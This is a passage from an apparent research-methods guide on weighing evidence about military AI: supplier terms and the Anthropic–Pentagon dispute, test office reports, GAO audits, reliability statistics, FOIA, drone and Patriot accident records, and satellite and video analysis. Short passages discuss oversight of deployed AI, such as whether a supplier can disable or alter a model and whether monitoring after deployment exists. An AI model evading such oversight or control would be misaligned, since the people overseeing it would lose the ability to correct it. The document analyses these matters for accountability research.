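Step 3 can also produce evidence when the records stay secret. If each review takes one person a full working day, an office with two employees can complete only about 42 reviews a month, however many systems need them. A large staff is much weaker evidence, since its members may be doing other work.

### Suppliers' terms and the Anthropic dispute

Companies that sell AI models publish terms of use that list forbidden purposes, but a government contract can relax these terms. Researchers need to save dated copies of the published terms and ask which terms apply to the military version.

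The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in early 2026 made some of these private negotiations public. Anthropic wanted to bar the use of its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and in fully autonomous weapons. In a February statement, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models were not reliable enough for such weapons. He also said the Pentagon already used Claude for work including intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations.

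The Pentagon insisted on the right to use the model for all lawful purposes. Its spokesman said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons without human involvement, but would not let a company dictate how it made operational decisions. The January strategy had already required "any lawful use" wording in AI contracts.

Each side had a reasonable point. A military that has planned an operation around a supplier's software can't easily let the supplier veto its use halfway through. But "lawful" is a weak limit on autonomous weapons, because American policy allows them after review and the Pentagon can change that policy itself. Anthropic's clause would have added a restriction that the law didn't contain.

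Anthropic sued in March, after the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Government lawyers argued in court papers that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during military operations. The company replied that it couldn't do either once Claude was running on the military's classified systems. The two accounts conflict on a technical fact that outsiders can't check. If Anthropic was right, it probably couldn't monitor how the military used Claude on those systems either, and its terms depended heavily on the military's good faith.

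The dispute also showed that Anthropic's objection to fully autonomous weapons did not rule out software that proposes targets to people. Kane and Chaudhry write, citing the Washington Post, that US Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets on the first day of the Iran war. Researchers therefore can't assume that a safety-minded company's terms keep its model out of targeting.

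The Pentagon's refusal is only weak evidence that it planned to let Claude control weapons, with a likelihood ratio a little above 1. The Pentagon would probably have rejected a supplier's veto whether or not it had such a plan.

On 1 May the Pentagon raised the number of leading AI suppliers cleared for its most highly classified networks from one to eight, according to Kane and Chaudhry. Each supplier may have negotiated different limits. NSPM-11 then directed agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company could disable or secretly change a system the military relies on. That may protect soldiers from a sudden loss of service, but it makes suppliers' terms a weaker check on military conduct.

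### What a missing rule can prove

A published rule proves that an institution stated a duty on a given date. It makes the required conduct somewhat more likely, especially if the rule names an official, requires a record and carries a penalty. The strength of a missing rule as evidence depends on where the researcher has looked.

Researchers can confirm that a policy contains no ban by reading its full text. Directive 3000.09 does not ban autonomous weapons, so an official who claims that it does is mistaken. If researchers find no public rule on how long an officer must study a target, that is much weaker evidence that no rule exists, because there may be one in a classified order. NSPM-11, for example, calls for a classified annex.

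Targeting doctrine may be another example. Sputnik's *媒体：五角大楼允许AI在未来军事目标选择中发挥更大作用* (2026), a Chinese-language article from Russia's state news agency, relays a Western report about an internal Pentagon document. According to that report, the Pentagon has revised its doctrine to allow for a possible move from actions that people initiate to actions that AI initiates under human control. Sputnik has an interest in alarming its readers, and the article wrongly calls Maven a flight-control platform, so its claims need independent confirmation. But it also quotes a Joint Chiefs spokesperson acknowledging the revision. Researchers could therefore ask the Joint Chiefs for the revised text, or at least for its date and the passage on who may initiate an attack.

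## Using official tests, audits and accident records

Government testers, auditors and accident investigators can examine military systems that outside researchers never see, and they publish part of what they find. Their findings are usually better evidence about reliability than a contract or a policy, because they have tried the equipment or questioned the people who run it. Researchers need to know how much the officials examined and what they left out of the public version.

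### What the test office publishes and withholds

The Defense Science Board (2024), a panel that advises the Pentagon, describes developmental testing as a check that a system can meet its design requirements. In operational testing, ordinary troops use the system in conditions close to combat. A detector might find 95% of vehicles in a developmental test on stored images but fail its operational test because the data link is slow or the crew can't read the screen.

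The Pentagon's Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) independently oversees operational testing and publishes an unclassified annual report with a short entry on each of dozens of programmes. The *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) came out in March 2026 and covers the year to 30 September 2025. Its appendix includes the oversight list, which names the systems whose testing DOT&E supervises. A system can be listed because it is expensive, is of strong interest to Congress or the Pentagon, or provides a critical combat capability. A cheap targeting program could easily be missing from the list.

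The office judges whether a system is effective (a unit can complete its mission with it), suitable (reliable, safe and usable) and survivable. It also judges whether the testing was adequate, and it makes sense to read that rating first. In fiscal 2025 the office rated the testing adequate in 16 of 26 evaluations, partially adequate in six and inadequate in four. The reasons for the lower ratings included systems that were fielded early without any operational test and test versions that differed from the ones troops received. The second problem matters a great deal for AI because suppliers change software so often.

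DOT&E publishes much less than it writes. It completed 43 reports in fiscal 2025, 28 of them evaluations of individual systems for the armed services, Congress or the secretary. Its annual report only summarises this work, and some findings stay secret. The public entry on missile defence, for example, refers readers to a classified assessment for further information and recommendations. But the annual report also lists work done for Congress, including a completed response to the Senate Armed Services Committee on "Testing for Artificial Intelligence System Survivability", which researchers can request by title.

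The yearly totals are easy to overinterpret. DOT&E rated four of 11 systems effective in fiscal 2025, or 36%, compared with 53% over the previous nine years. The apparent decline could be due to chance, because with only 11 systems the 95% interval runs from about 11% to 69%. The office also doesn't choose systems at random, so a year with several troubled programmes can lower the figure even if equipment in general is no worse.

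### An entry on AI-enabled command software

The Air Force is developing a set of programs called Cloud-Based Command and Control to replace older systems for managing air operations. The programs are part of a larger portfolio, the Advanced Battle Management System, and their first users include the command that defends North American airspace. HigherGov's *Advanced Battle Management System (ABMS)*, a summary of budget documents, describes the new applications as enhanced by AI and machine learning.

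DOT&E's *Advanced Battle Management System (ABMS)*, an entry in the fiscal 2024 report, reports that the Air Force released a new version of the software every quarter. The Air Force had scheduled an operational assessment to coincide with one release, but its own test centre postponed the assessment because the software was immature. No other part of the portfolio had an operational test scheduled by then.

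This is strong evidence that the software was not ready for the assessment at that time, because the testers had access to it and no obvious reason to invent a problem that would embarrass their own service. It is weak evidence about the AI, since "immature" could mean that a model gave bad recommendations, but could equally mean that the map kept freezing or a promised function was missing. The postponement also left the public with no verdict on whether the software was effective.

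The Air Force releases a new version every quarter, so any yearly report soon goes out of date. The fiscal 2025 report appeared more than five months after the period it covers, enough time for another version or two. A researcher following the programme can check later entries for the date of the postponed assessment, the version tested and how many operators took part.

### The effect of the 2025 staff cuts

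In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to cut its civilian staff and drop redundant work and any functions the law did not require. According to a letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2026), the planned cuts were about 74% of the staff and almost 80% of the budget. The letter also cites GAO as reporting that authorised civilian posts fell from 126 to 30.

A table in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) gives somewhat different figures, with rows that add up to 89 posts in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 in January 2026. The table may leave out units that the reorganisation abolished, which would explain the lower starting figure. Both counts fall to 30, but anyone who used that number for 2026 would miss the 15 posts the office had regained by January.

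The office's output changed less than its staffing did. The figures below come from GAO's table and the annual reports, including DOT&E's report for fiscal 2024.

| | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Systems on the oversight list | 265 | 173 |
| Individual test plans approved | 65 | 87 |
| Reports completed | 47 | 43 |

The last two rows are weak evidence that the cuts did no harm. Hegseth ordered the cuts only four months before fiscal 2025 ended, and staff had presumably done much of the year's work by then. The figures for fiscal 2026 will be a much better test.

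DOT&E's oversight list shrank by 92 systems. *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*, an analysis by the watchdog group POGO, counts 99 programmes removed, including operational testing of the Army's new rifle. Both figures could be right if DOT&E added seven others. Some of the reduction was bookkeeping, because the office merged entries for related programmes.

GAO was critical of the reorganisation overall, though it found that some processes had been streamlined. It said the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports the auditors' concern that troops could receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls". Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) describes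 a particular worry about programmes being fast-tracked to the field. DOT&E wrote that measuring the risk of AI-enabled systems takes expertise in software integration and data analysis, and that it plans to study what gaps the recent cuts have left.

The cuts make the office's silence less informative to outside researchers. Suppose the fully staffed office had a 60% chance of publishing something about a serious fault, and the smaller office has a 25% chance. Before the cuts, silence was 2.5 times as likely for a system without a serious fault as for a system with one (100% against 40%). Now it is only about 1.3 times as likely (100% against 75%). Published criticism is still as informative as before, provided the test behind it was adequate.

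### What ten officials told GAO

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (GAO-27-107837, 14 October 2026) examined how the Pentagon carries out its policy on responsible AI. The policy includes six broad tenets on matters such as oversight, verification and monitoring, which come from a 2021 memo. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out in NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) that the memo is not a department instruction, although the Pentagon had signalled that staff should follow it.

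GAO surveyed ten parts of the Pentagon about one AI project each. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog post on the audit, lists them as five armed services, three defence agencies, Special Operations Command and Cyber Command. The projects included automatic target recognition and AI agents. According to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026), the survey ran from 12 June to 14 August 2025, so the answers predate the AI strategy of January 2026.

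Three results attracted most of the attention:

- Six officials said their teams had identified risks in using the project in an operational environment, and four said they had not.
- Four said the project's requirements were not aligned with the responsible-AI tenets.
- Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment, and seven said that someone would.

A careful team should find risks, so the six teams that reported them may have done their job well, and their systems were not necessarily unsafe. The four that reported none may have had low-risk projects, started too recently to know, or never looked. Czyz told NPR that some of the projects were at an early stage.

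The news reports also differ on the second result. NPR wrote that requirements "weren't" aligned, while EconoTimes made the stronger claim that no requirements matched the tenets. A project with some aligned requirements could still fit NPR's wording. Researchers should check the wording of the question and the possible answers before quoting a survey result.

Ten projects are too few to support a percentage for the whole Pentagon, which had reported 378 AI uses by February 2026. If GAO had drawn the ten at random, three "don't know" answers would mean that the share for all projects could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%, or roughly 25 to 250 of the 378. But GAO took one project from each organisation, so even that range isn't justified, and GAO warned against generalising from the ten.

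The survey can still refute sweeping claims. If an official said that everyone running a Pentagon AI project knows how it will be monitored, the three "don't know" answers would disprove the claim. Such admissions are fairly credible, but the seven assurances that monitoring would take place are weaker evidence because they were predictions and agreed with official policy.

Researchers also can't assume that these results describe the same projects. Six officials found risks and three were unsure about monitoring, but these could be nine different people, so researchers can't tell from the published totals whether any project with known risks lacked a monitoring plan. They could ask GAO this without asking it to name a system.

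GAO's findings about the central oversight bodies are firmer because they don't depend on the sample. The council that coordinates responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025 and still had no charter. The division in charge of the policy had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. By April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's plan for responsible AI were unfinished. Bot Mutiny describes two survey responses that help explain why willing staff might struggle. The Marine Corps reported that responsible-AI tools were unavailable in the classified environment, and the Air Force reported that suppliers' proprietary models were opaque.

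Auditors face obstacles too. GAO reported that during six months of 2023, the Pentagon was late with 55% of its comments on draft reports and almost 70% of its sensitivity reviews, which can delay publication. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of DoD Processes and Procedures for Addressing Information Requests* (2025) recommended that the Pentagon and GAO agree on procedures for requests involving highly sensitive information.

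Researchers can use GAO's website to check whether agencies have carried out its recommendations, and they should read the explanation as well as the status. GAO closed one recommendation on AI strategy as implemented because the Pentagon had issued a new strategy with the necessary elements, but that doesn't show that staff changed how they work.

### How many clean trials are enough

A test without a single failure doesn't show that a system never fails. Suppose that each trial has the same probability of failure, *p*, and that the trials are independent. The probability that all *n* trials succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

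(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the upper bound is about 3/*n*.

| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% |
| 100 | about 3% |
| 300 | about 1% |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% |

Showing that a failure rate is below 1% takes about 300 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, about 475 are needed in total. Even a 1% failure rate may be too high. Software with that rate would have made about 130 errors if it had checked the 13,000 targets from the Iran war.

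The calculation works only if the trials are independent. Three hundred frames from one video of the same truck are closer to one trial than to 300, because whatever makes the software succeed or fail in one frame is probably present in the next. The bound also applies only to the conditions and software version tested, so the count has to start again after a significant update.

Live tests of expensive weapons fall far short of these numbers. FlightGlobal reports that only one of three tests of a new American anti-radar missile succeeded in fiscal 2025. On that evidence alone, the missile's true success rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 91%. Three tests are too few to calculate a useful reliability figure, though engineers can still learn a lot by finding out why the other two went wrong.

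Image-recognition software is cheaper to test because engineers can run it on thousands of stored pictures. These tests can measure detection well, but they don't include a tired crew, a jammed link or an enemy using decoys. *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, from the Pentagon's office for developmental testing, acknowledges that many AI components are difficult to test comprehensively. When officials announce that a system passed its tests, a good question to ask is how many independent trials there were.

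### Requesting records and appealing refusals

Under the US Freedom of Information Act, anyone can ask a federal agency for its records, including people who are not American citizens. A request for a military test or accident report usually goes like this:

1. **Find the office that holds the record.** Each armed service has its own request office and its own operational test organisation. GAO found that DOT&E relies on a repository run by a contractor, the Institute for Defense Analyses, for its digital test data, so a request for that data should mention the repository.
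2. **Name the document.** Give a title, a date range and a contract or programme number. "All records about Maven" invites years of delay, while "the test plan approved in March 2025" gives staff something to search for. Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) is public and can help with the official vocabulary.
3. **Ask for partial release.** The agency must release any part that it can reasonably separate from the exempt material. Ask for a fee waiver in the same letter, and explain how the record would help the public understand the government's work.
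4. **Track the deadline.** The agency has 20 working days to decide, and can take ten more in unusual circumstances. In practice, military requests often take months or years.
5. **Identify the reason for a refusal.** Exemption 1 covers classified information, exemption 3 covers material that another law protects, exemption 4 covers trade secrets, and exemption 5 covers internal advice and drafts.
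6. **Appeal.** The requester has at least 90 days. Useful arguments are that staff searched the wrong office, withheld whole pages to protect a few lines, or refused to release something that officials had already made public.
7. **Seek mediation or sue.** The Office of Government Information Services mediates disputes for free. A federal judge can order the agency to list what it withheld and justify each decision.

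Researchers can instead request a mandatory declassification review of a classified document if they can identify it precisely, and they can appeal the decision to a panel of several agencies. In Britain, a requester first asks the ministry for an internal review and can then complain to the Information Commissioner.

A lawsuit can greatly help researchers obtain official records. The New York Times, for example, sued to obtain the Pentagon's files on civilian casualties. But litigation is expensive, and a news organisation with its own lawyers has a much better chance of success than a student working alone.

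An agency's refusal to release a record can also be evidence. If it withholds a 40-page test report as a trade secret, it has confirmed that the report exists and roughly how long it is. The requester can then ask for the report's date, the name of the organisation that ran the test and the table of contents, which are harder to claim as trade secrets.

The US Air Force often conducts two investigations of an aircraft accident. A safety board looks for ways to prevent another, and the service keeps much of its work confidential so that witnesses will speak freely. A separate accident investigation board prepares a report for public release. A researcher who asks only for the safety report may be refused even though the other report is available.

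### Drone crashes in the released files

The Washington Post's 2014 series *When Drones Fall From the Sky* is the best-known use of these records. Craig Whitlock and colleagues used the Freedom of Information Act to obtain more than 50,000 pages of accident reports and other records. They counted 418 major accidents involving large American military drones between September 2001 and the end of 2013. Of these, 194 destroyed the drone or caused at least $2 million of damage, and the other 224 each caused between $500,000 and $2 million.

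The Post also used the files to trace crashes to pilot error, mechanical defects, poor ability to see and avoid other aircraft, and unreliable communications. In more than a quarter of the crashes it examined, the link between pilot and drone failed around the time of the accident. Nobody died in these accidents, but some drones came down close to people.

This is strong evidence, because military investigators had examined the wreckage and the flight data. The total is a minimum, since it leaves out small drones and less costly accidents. Most of these aircraft had a remote pilot and little or no AI, so the study is a better guide to the risk of losing a control link than to the reliability of targeting software.

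### Turning accidents into rates

An accident count means little without the number of hours flown. Forty crashes in a million hours is a much better record than ten crashes in 50,000 hours. The US military usually reports accidents per 100,000 flight hours. The Post reported that the Air Force's Predator drone had a rate of 13.7 for the most serious accidents during its first dozen years, and 4.79 from 2009 onwards. The rate for F-16 fighters in the later period was 1.96.

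Rates based on a few accidents are very uncertain. Suppose a drone fleet has four accidents in 100,000 hours. If accidents happen independently and at a constant rate, the 95% interval for the true rate is about 1.1 to 10.2 accidents per 100,000 hours. The chance of four or more accidents is only 2.5% at the lower rate, as is the chance of four or fewer at the higher rate.

If the same fleet has eight accidents in its next 100,000 hours, its estimated accident rate doubles, but the increase could easily be chance because the new interval, about 3.5 to 16, overlaps heavily with the old one. Forty accidents in a million hours would again give an estimated rate of 4 per 100,000, but with a narrower interval of about 3 to 5.5.

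The choice of denominator can also change a comparison. If a drone has four accidents per 100,000 flight hours and a fighter has two, the drone has twice as many accidents per hour. But if the drone flies for 20 hours at a time and the fighter for two, the drone has 20 times as many accidents per flight, because 100,000 hours is 5,000 drone flights but 50,000 fighter flights. The per-flight comparison is more informative if most accidents happen during take-off and landing. Flight hours would be a poor denominator for targeting software, so researchers would want the number of targets it proposed.

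### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is an American air-defence system that can identify, track and engage targets largely automatically. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft: a British Tornado on 23 March, killing both crew members, and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Between these incidents, an American F-16 pilot fired at a Patriot radar that had locked on to the F-16.

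Official reviews later explained much of what went wrong. A British board of inquiry found that the Patriot system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The aircraft's identification signal had probably failed. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They had trained to react quickly, trust the system and deal with general threats rather than recognise false alarms. The board thought the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed if the crew had waited. American investigators found that the F/A-18 had also been mistaken for a missile.

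The crew were in the loop but had very little control. They had the authority to refuse to fire, but they had almost no time to decide, and the most important information on their screen was wrong.

A Defense Science Board task force reached a similar conclusion about Patriot as a whole in a 2005 summary of its review. It described the operating procedures as largely automatic and found that operators had learned to trust the software. It recommended more operator involvement, which would require changes to the software, displays and training. The task force also noted that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the campaign, and that there were so many Patriot units in the area that even a very unlikely failure could kill someone. Two shootdowns in 41,000 sorties is about one in 20,000. By the 3/*n* rule, testers would have needed about 60,000 trials without a failure to show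 beforehand that the rate was lower than that.

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot for decades, examined the operators' role in *Patriot Wars* (2017), a paper for CNAS. He argued that the Army had automated the system without thinking carefully enough about what people would still have to do. Operators spent most of their time watching a machine that was usually right, which people do badly for long periods, and then had to spot a rare mistake within seconds. Their training relied too much on routine drills and too little on judgement. Hawley also linked operators' trust in the system to its apparent success against Iraqi missiles in 1991, which outside analysts later disputed.

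These reviews are unusually good evidence of automation bias in combat, because investigators could question the crews and examine the system's data. They don't show how often the bias occurs with other systems. A Maven user who reviews a building for an hour faces a different task from a Patriot crew who believe a missile is about to hit them. But researchers can draw on the reviews for specific questions about any new system, such as whether training includes deliberate false alarms and whether the screen shows the software's confidence level.

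The shootdowns were investigated thoroughly because friendly aircraft were destroyed and people died. Many software faults leave no such record. Military safety offices classify accidents mainly by injury, death and the cost of damage, and a targeting program that puts the wrong building at the top of a list damages no military property. If an analyst catches the mistake, there may be no report at all. If a pilot bombs the building, the case may go to lawyers or a civilian-casualty team, who could record it as an intelligence error without mentioning the software. Even after a crash, investigators may choose "operator error" when the operator followed a bad recommendation. Searching accident files for "AI" or "software" will miss such cases, so researchers should also search for phrases such as "misidentification", "incorrect track" and "loss of link", and read the narrative as well as the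 official cause.

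## Examining satellite images, video and wreckage

Accident files exist only when an armed force records what went wrong, but satellite images, video and wreckage can give outside researchers evidence even when it doesn't. This is often strong evidence of where a weapon was and what it hit, but weak evidence of what its software did.

### What commercial satellites can see

The resolution of a satellite image is roughly the width of ground that one pixel covers. The figures below are approximate.

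| Source | Ground covered by one pixel | Usual gap between images | How an eight-metre truck appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe's free Sentinel-2 images | 10 m | Five days | About one pixel |
| Planet Labs' fleet of small satellites | 3–4 m | One day | Two or three pixels long |
| The sharpest commercial satellites | 30 cm | Taken to order, often daily | About 27 pixels long |

When each pixel of a satellite image covers 30 centimetres of ground, an analyst can usually tell a truck from an armoured vehicle and pick out a large drone on a runway. A quadcopter half a metre wide is about two pixels across and can't be distinguished from other small objects. Clouds block ordinary cameras. Radar satellites work through cloud and at night, but their images are harder to read.

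Even a sharp satellite image will miss a test if it is taken at the wrong time. Suppose a unit tests a drone outdoors for two hours during a 12-hour day, and a satellite takes one picture a day. The chance of catching the test is 2/12, or 17%. If cloud covers the site half the time, the chance falls to about 8%. One empty picture is therefore almost no evidence that the site is idle. A month of empty pictures is stronger evidence, because if the unit tested every day, the chance of missing it for 30 days in a row would be about 7%.

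People who know when satellites pass overhead can hide their activity from them. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which monitors the arms embargo on the country, found that smugglers either paused unloading weapons during the 90 minutes a day when commercial satellites passed over in daylight or unloaded only at night. They also used shipping containers as screens.

### Locating, dating and comparing images

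Analysts usually take a photograph or video through these steps:

1. **Find the earliest copy.** Later copies may have lost their date or gained a false caption.
2. **List the fixed features,** such as road junctions, towers, rooflines and hills.
3. **Match them to a satellite image.** The spacing and angles between several features have to fit, since one similar water tower proves little.
4. **Narrow the date.** If a wall in the video is missing from Monday's satellite image and present in Thursday's, someone filmed the video after Monday's image.
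5. **Estimate the time from shadows.** The height of an object divided by the length of its shadow is the tangent of the sun's angle above the horizon. A six-metre pole with a six-metre shadow puts the sun at 45 degrees. At a known place and date that happens at most twice, and the shadow's direction separates morning from afternoon.
6. **Compare before and after.** The two satellite images should have a similar season and viewing angle, because long winter shadows can look like damage.

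The UN Panel of Experts on Libya used several of these steps on a photograph of a Turkish-made anti-aircraft gun on the back of a low loader. The investigators matched the background to the gates of Tripoli's port, but needed other records to connect the gun with a ship. Social media posts from 16 January 2020 reported that a cargo ship had made a secret call at the port, and a fuel delivery note confirmed that the ship was there that day.

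### What images reveal about military AI

Satellite images can show that an armed force has built a test range, how many large uncrewed aircraft or boats are in the open, and whether some have moved to a base near a war. Counting needs care because the numbers can change quickly. In 2020 the UN Panel of Experts on Libya published counts of military vehicles at Sidi Barani, an Egyptian airbase near the Libyan border. There were none on 24 April, 38 on 7 May, 202 on 30 May, 336 on 7 June and 247 a week later.

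The highest count is the minimum number of vehicles that passed through the base. The counts can't be added up, because many of the same vehicles appear in several images. The fall in June could mean that 89 vehicles had left for Libya, or that some had moved under cover. The investigators called the pattern "highly indicative" of a land supply route, which is a fair description. They disclosed that the images came from a single social media source, with some support from commercial satellites, and that they were still obtaining their own images.

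A researcher could count uncrewed boats at a naval base in the same way to estimate how fast a fleet is growing, but the images would not show whether the boats steer themselves. A remotely controlled boat and an autonomous one can have the same hull and may differ only in software. Similarly, rows of mock-up tanks at a test range suggest that someone is testing sensors or weapons, but an army would lay out the same targets for human pilots.

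Images also cannot identify who made a decision. The Panel noted that satellite pictures could show the type of a cargo aircraft but not who operated it. After explosions killed 17 civilians at Qasr Bin Ghashir, a town south of Tripoli, the Panel's imagery clearly showed heavy bombardment but was not sharp enough to identify the munitions. In Iran, images of the damaged school in Minab can help establish what a weapon hit, but not whether software had put the building on a target list.

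### The withheld images of the Iran war

Many newsrooms and researchers get their satellite images from Planet Labs, a Californian company. *US Satellite Firm Blacks Out Iran War Images Per US Government Request*, an Antiwar.com article, reports that Planet imposed a 96-hour delay on new images of the Gulf states on 6 March 2026. According to New Space Economy (2026), the company confirmed on 10 March that it was imposing a 14-day delay covering more of the Middle East.

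On 4 April Planet told customers that it would indefinitely withhold images of Iran and the surrounding conflict region. Shakil (2026) reported for Reuters that the company was complying with a US government request to all satellite imagery providers. KeepTrack (2026), a satellite-tracking site, stressed that the request was not an order. It is less clear how far Vantor, Planet's main American competitor, complied. New Space Economy describes March reports that Vantor had either introduced extra controls or was considering them.

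The new policy applied retroactively to images from 9 March onward, according to the customer email quoted by The Wire (2026), so it covered most of the 38 days of American strikes. Planet said it would still release some images case by case, for urgent needs or in the public interest, and expected the policy to last until the conflict ended.

There is a real security argument for a delay, because Iran could use fresh pictures to find aircraft on an allied base or check whether its missiles had hit. The argument weakens as the pictures age, and it is weaker still for a month-old image of a bombed Iranian street. TheWrap's *Satellite Company Halts Distribution of Images That Help Press Cover Iran War* (2026) reports that news organisations expected the hold to make the war much harder to document.

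Other sources of satellite images remained available. TheWrap illustrated its article with a picture of a burning port on the Gulf of Oman, made from European Sentinel data of 13 March. Planet was withholding its own images from that date. Sentinel images can show a plume of smoke many kilometres long, but they are too coarse to show a hole in a roof.

During the hold, the lack of a picture showing damage to a warehouse is no evidence against a claim that someone bombed it, whereas in a normal month, clear daily pictures of the warehouse undamaged would be good evidence. The pictures that Planet did release are a selection, so researchers can't use the share that show civilian damage to estimate the share across the war. Researchers can guard against these mistakes by recording the date the satellite took each image and the date the public could first obtain it.

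### Patriot's record on news film

The dispute over how well the Patriot air-defence system worked in the 1991 Gulf War is the best precedent for judging a weapon's performance from public footage. Patriot crews tried to shoot down the Scud missiles that Iraq fired at Israel and Saudi Arabia. The US Army's data was classified, and the Army repeatedly scaled back its claims of success.

| When | The Army's claim |
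|---|---|
| During the war and just after | 45 of 47 Scuds intercepted (96%) |
| Later | 80% in Saudi Arabia, 50% in Israel |
| By the time of the 1993 video study | Over 70% in Saudi Arabia, over 40% in Israel, just under 60% overall |

The middle row comes from an encyclopedia article, *Theodore Postol*. The other rows come from *Video Evidence on the Effectiveness of Patriot during the 1991 Gulf War* (1993), by George Lewis and Theodore Postol, who worked at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

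The Army counted some Scuds as "intercepted" without claiming that Patriot had destroyed their warheads. Its last claim amounted to about 27 successes in 46 engagements, but only about 24 destroyed warheads (52%). In the other three successes, the Army apparently believed that Patriot had pushed the Scud off course or weakened its explosion. The Army placed only 40% of the 24, or about ten, in its "highest confidence" category, and a project official told GAO that even this label did not mean the Army was certain.

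In April 1992, GAO reported that the evidence did not support the Army project manager's assessment of Patriot. In a second report that September, it found that the data needed to determine conclusively how well Patriot had performed did not exist. GAO had shown that the Army couldn't know its own success rate, but not that the missile had failed.

News crews had filmed many of the engagements from hotels in Riyadh and Tel Aviv, and one film had already corrected an official account. Slate's *How good are those Patriot missiles?* (2003) describes the night of 25 January 1991, when Patriots fell on Tel Aviv and the Army blamed the damage on Scuds. An ABC cameraman had recorded the incident, and an Israeli defence spokesman acknowledged that Patriots had caused the damage.

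#### Measuring a miss on a television screen

Lewis and Postol did not know where most of the cameras had stood or how far they had zoomed in, so they couldn't convert distances on the screen directly into metres. They got round this by comparing two distances within the same film:

1. Find the first frame that shows the Patriot's warhead exploding. Air stops the fireball almost at once, so its centre is a fixed point.
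2. Measure the distance on the screen from that centre to the Scud. This is the apparent miss distance.
3. Measure how far the Scud moves on the screen from one frame to the next. American television shows 30 frames a second, and the explosion may have happened at any moment between two frames, so this movement is the largest error the camera's speed can cause.
4. Divide the first distance by the second. If the result is about three or more, call it a clear miss.
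5. If the fireball covers the Scud, follow the film to see whether the warhead flies on or explodes on the ground.

A Scud at that height travelled about 70 metres between frames. In one attempted interception over Riyadh on 26 January, the apparent miss distance was nine times the distance the Scud appeared to move between frames. If the Patriot exploded near the Scud's path, the true miss distance was about 9 × 70 = 630 metres. The camera angle could reduce that figure to between 10% and 60% of its value, or 63 to 378 metres, for the angles that Lewis and Postol thought typical. GAO had reported that a Patriot needed to explode within a few metres of a Scud to have a good chance of destroying its warhead, so this one missed under any of these assumptions.

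A second Patriot exploded much closer to the same Scud, and its fireball covered the target. The warhead came out of the fireball and hit the ground 11 seconds later. The Army apparently scored the engagement as a success.

Lewis and Postol classified 33 intercept attempts from 18 engagements. Twenty-five were clear misses. In the other eight, the fireball covered the Scud, but each time the film showed the warhead flying on, an explosion on the ground, or both. They found no unambiguous case of a destroyed warhead and concluded that the success rate was very low and possibly zero.

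The rule for test trials without a failure also works for trials without a success. If the 18 filmed engagements were a random and independent sample, and none destroyed a warhead, the true success rate could plausibly be as high as about 15%. At the Army's rate of 52%, the chance of filming 18 failures in a row would be about 1 in 550,000. The sample wasn't random, because the crews filmed from cities and missed some engagements. But for the Army's figure to be correct, about 24 of the 28 engagements outside the sample would have to have been successes.

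#### The objections about camera speed

Raytheon, Patriot's main contractor, argued that ordinary television was too slow to show definitively whether an interceptor had hit or missed. The Army's own missile range also judged the videos useless for this purpose. The physicist Peter Zimmerman estimated distances in the videos by assuming the fireball was eight metres wide. He calculated that most of the apparent misses were too small to count, given an uncertainty of 70 metres.

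Lewis and Postol replied that the fireballs were, by their estimate, roughly 100 metres wide, which would make every distance on Zimmerman's scale more than ten times too short. They also pointed out that Zimmerman had measured the misses on the screen but had not measured the uncertainty the same way. On his own scale, the Scud moved less than eight metres between frames, and usually two or three. This second reply is stronger because it holds whatever the true size of the fireballs.

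The definition of success is harder to settle. Defenders of the missile wrote in *Response to Science & Global Security Article* that the two MIT researchers had chosen criteria that practically guaranteed a failure rate of 100%. A Patriot that knocks a Scud away from an airfield has arguably done its job even if the warhead explodes in the desert. But intercepting a Scud may also make things worse. Slate describes an engagement over Riyadh that counted as a success even though a large piece of the broken Scud hit an office building and killed someone.

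Six physicists later examined both sides' work in *Technical debate over Patriot performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999). They reported an "absolute contradiction" between the Army's scores and the video analysis. Together, the video and GAO's findings are very strong evidence against the Army's wartime figure of 96% and strong evidence against its final claim, but they don't establish an exact success rate.

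The method worked because the result of each engagement was visible in the sky and the critics could repeat the measurements from printed frames. It was less useful for explaining the misses. The Scuds were breaking up and spiralling as they fell, which would have made them hard targets for any software. But the film also showed at least five Patriots diving into the ground, which pointed to a software problem. After 25 January the Army changed the software to raise the minimum height for an interception, and Lewis and Postol knew of no such dives after that date.

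### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds a target and then crashes into it. Its reputation as the first autonomous weapon to hunt humans rests on a few sentences in a 548-page document.

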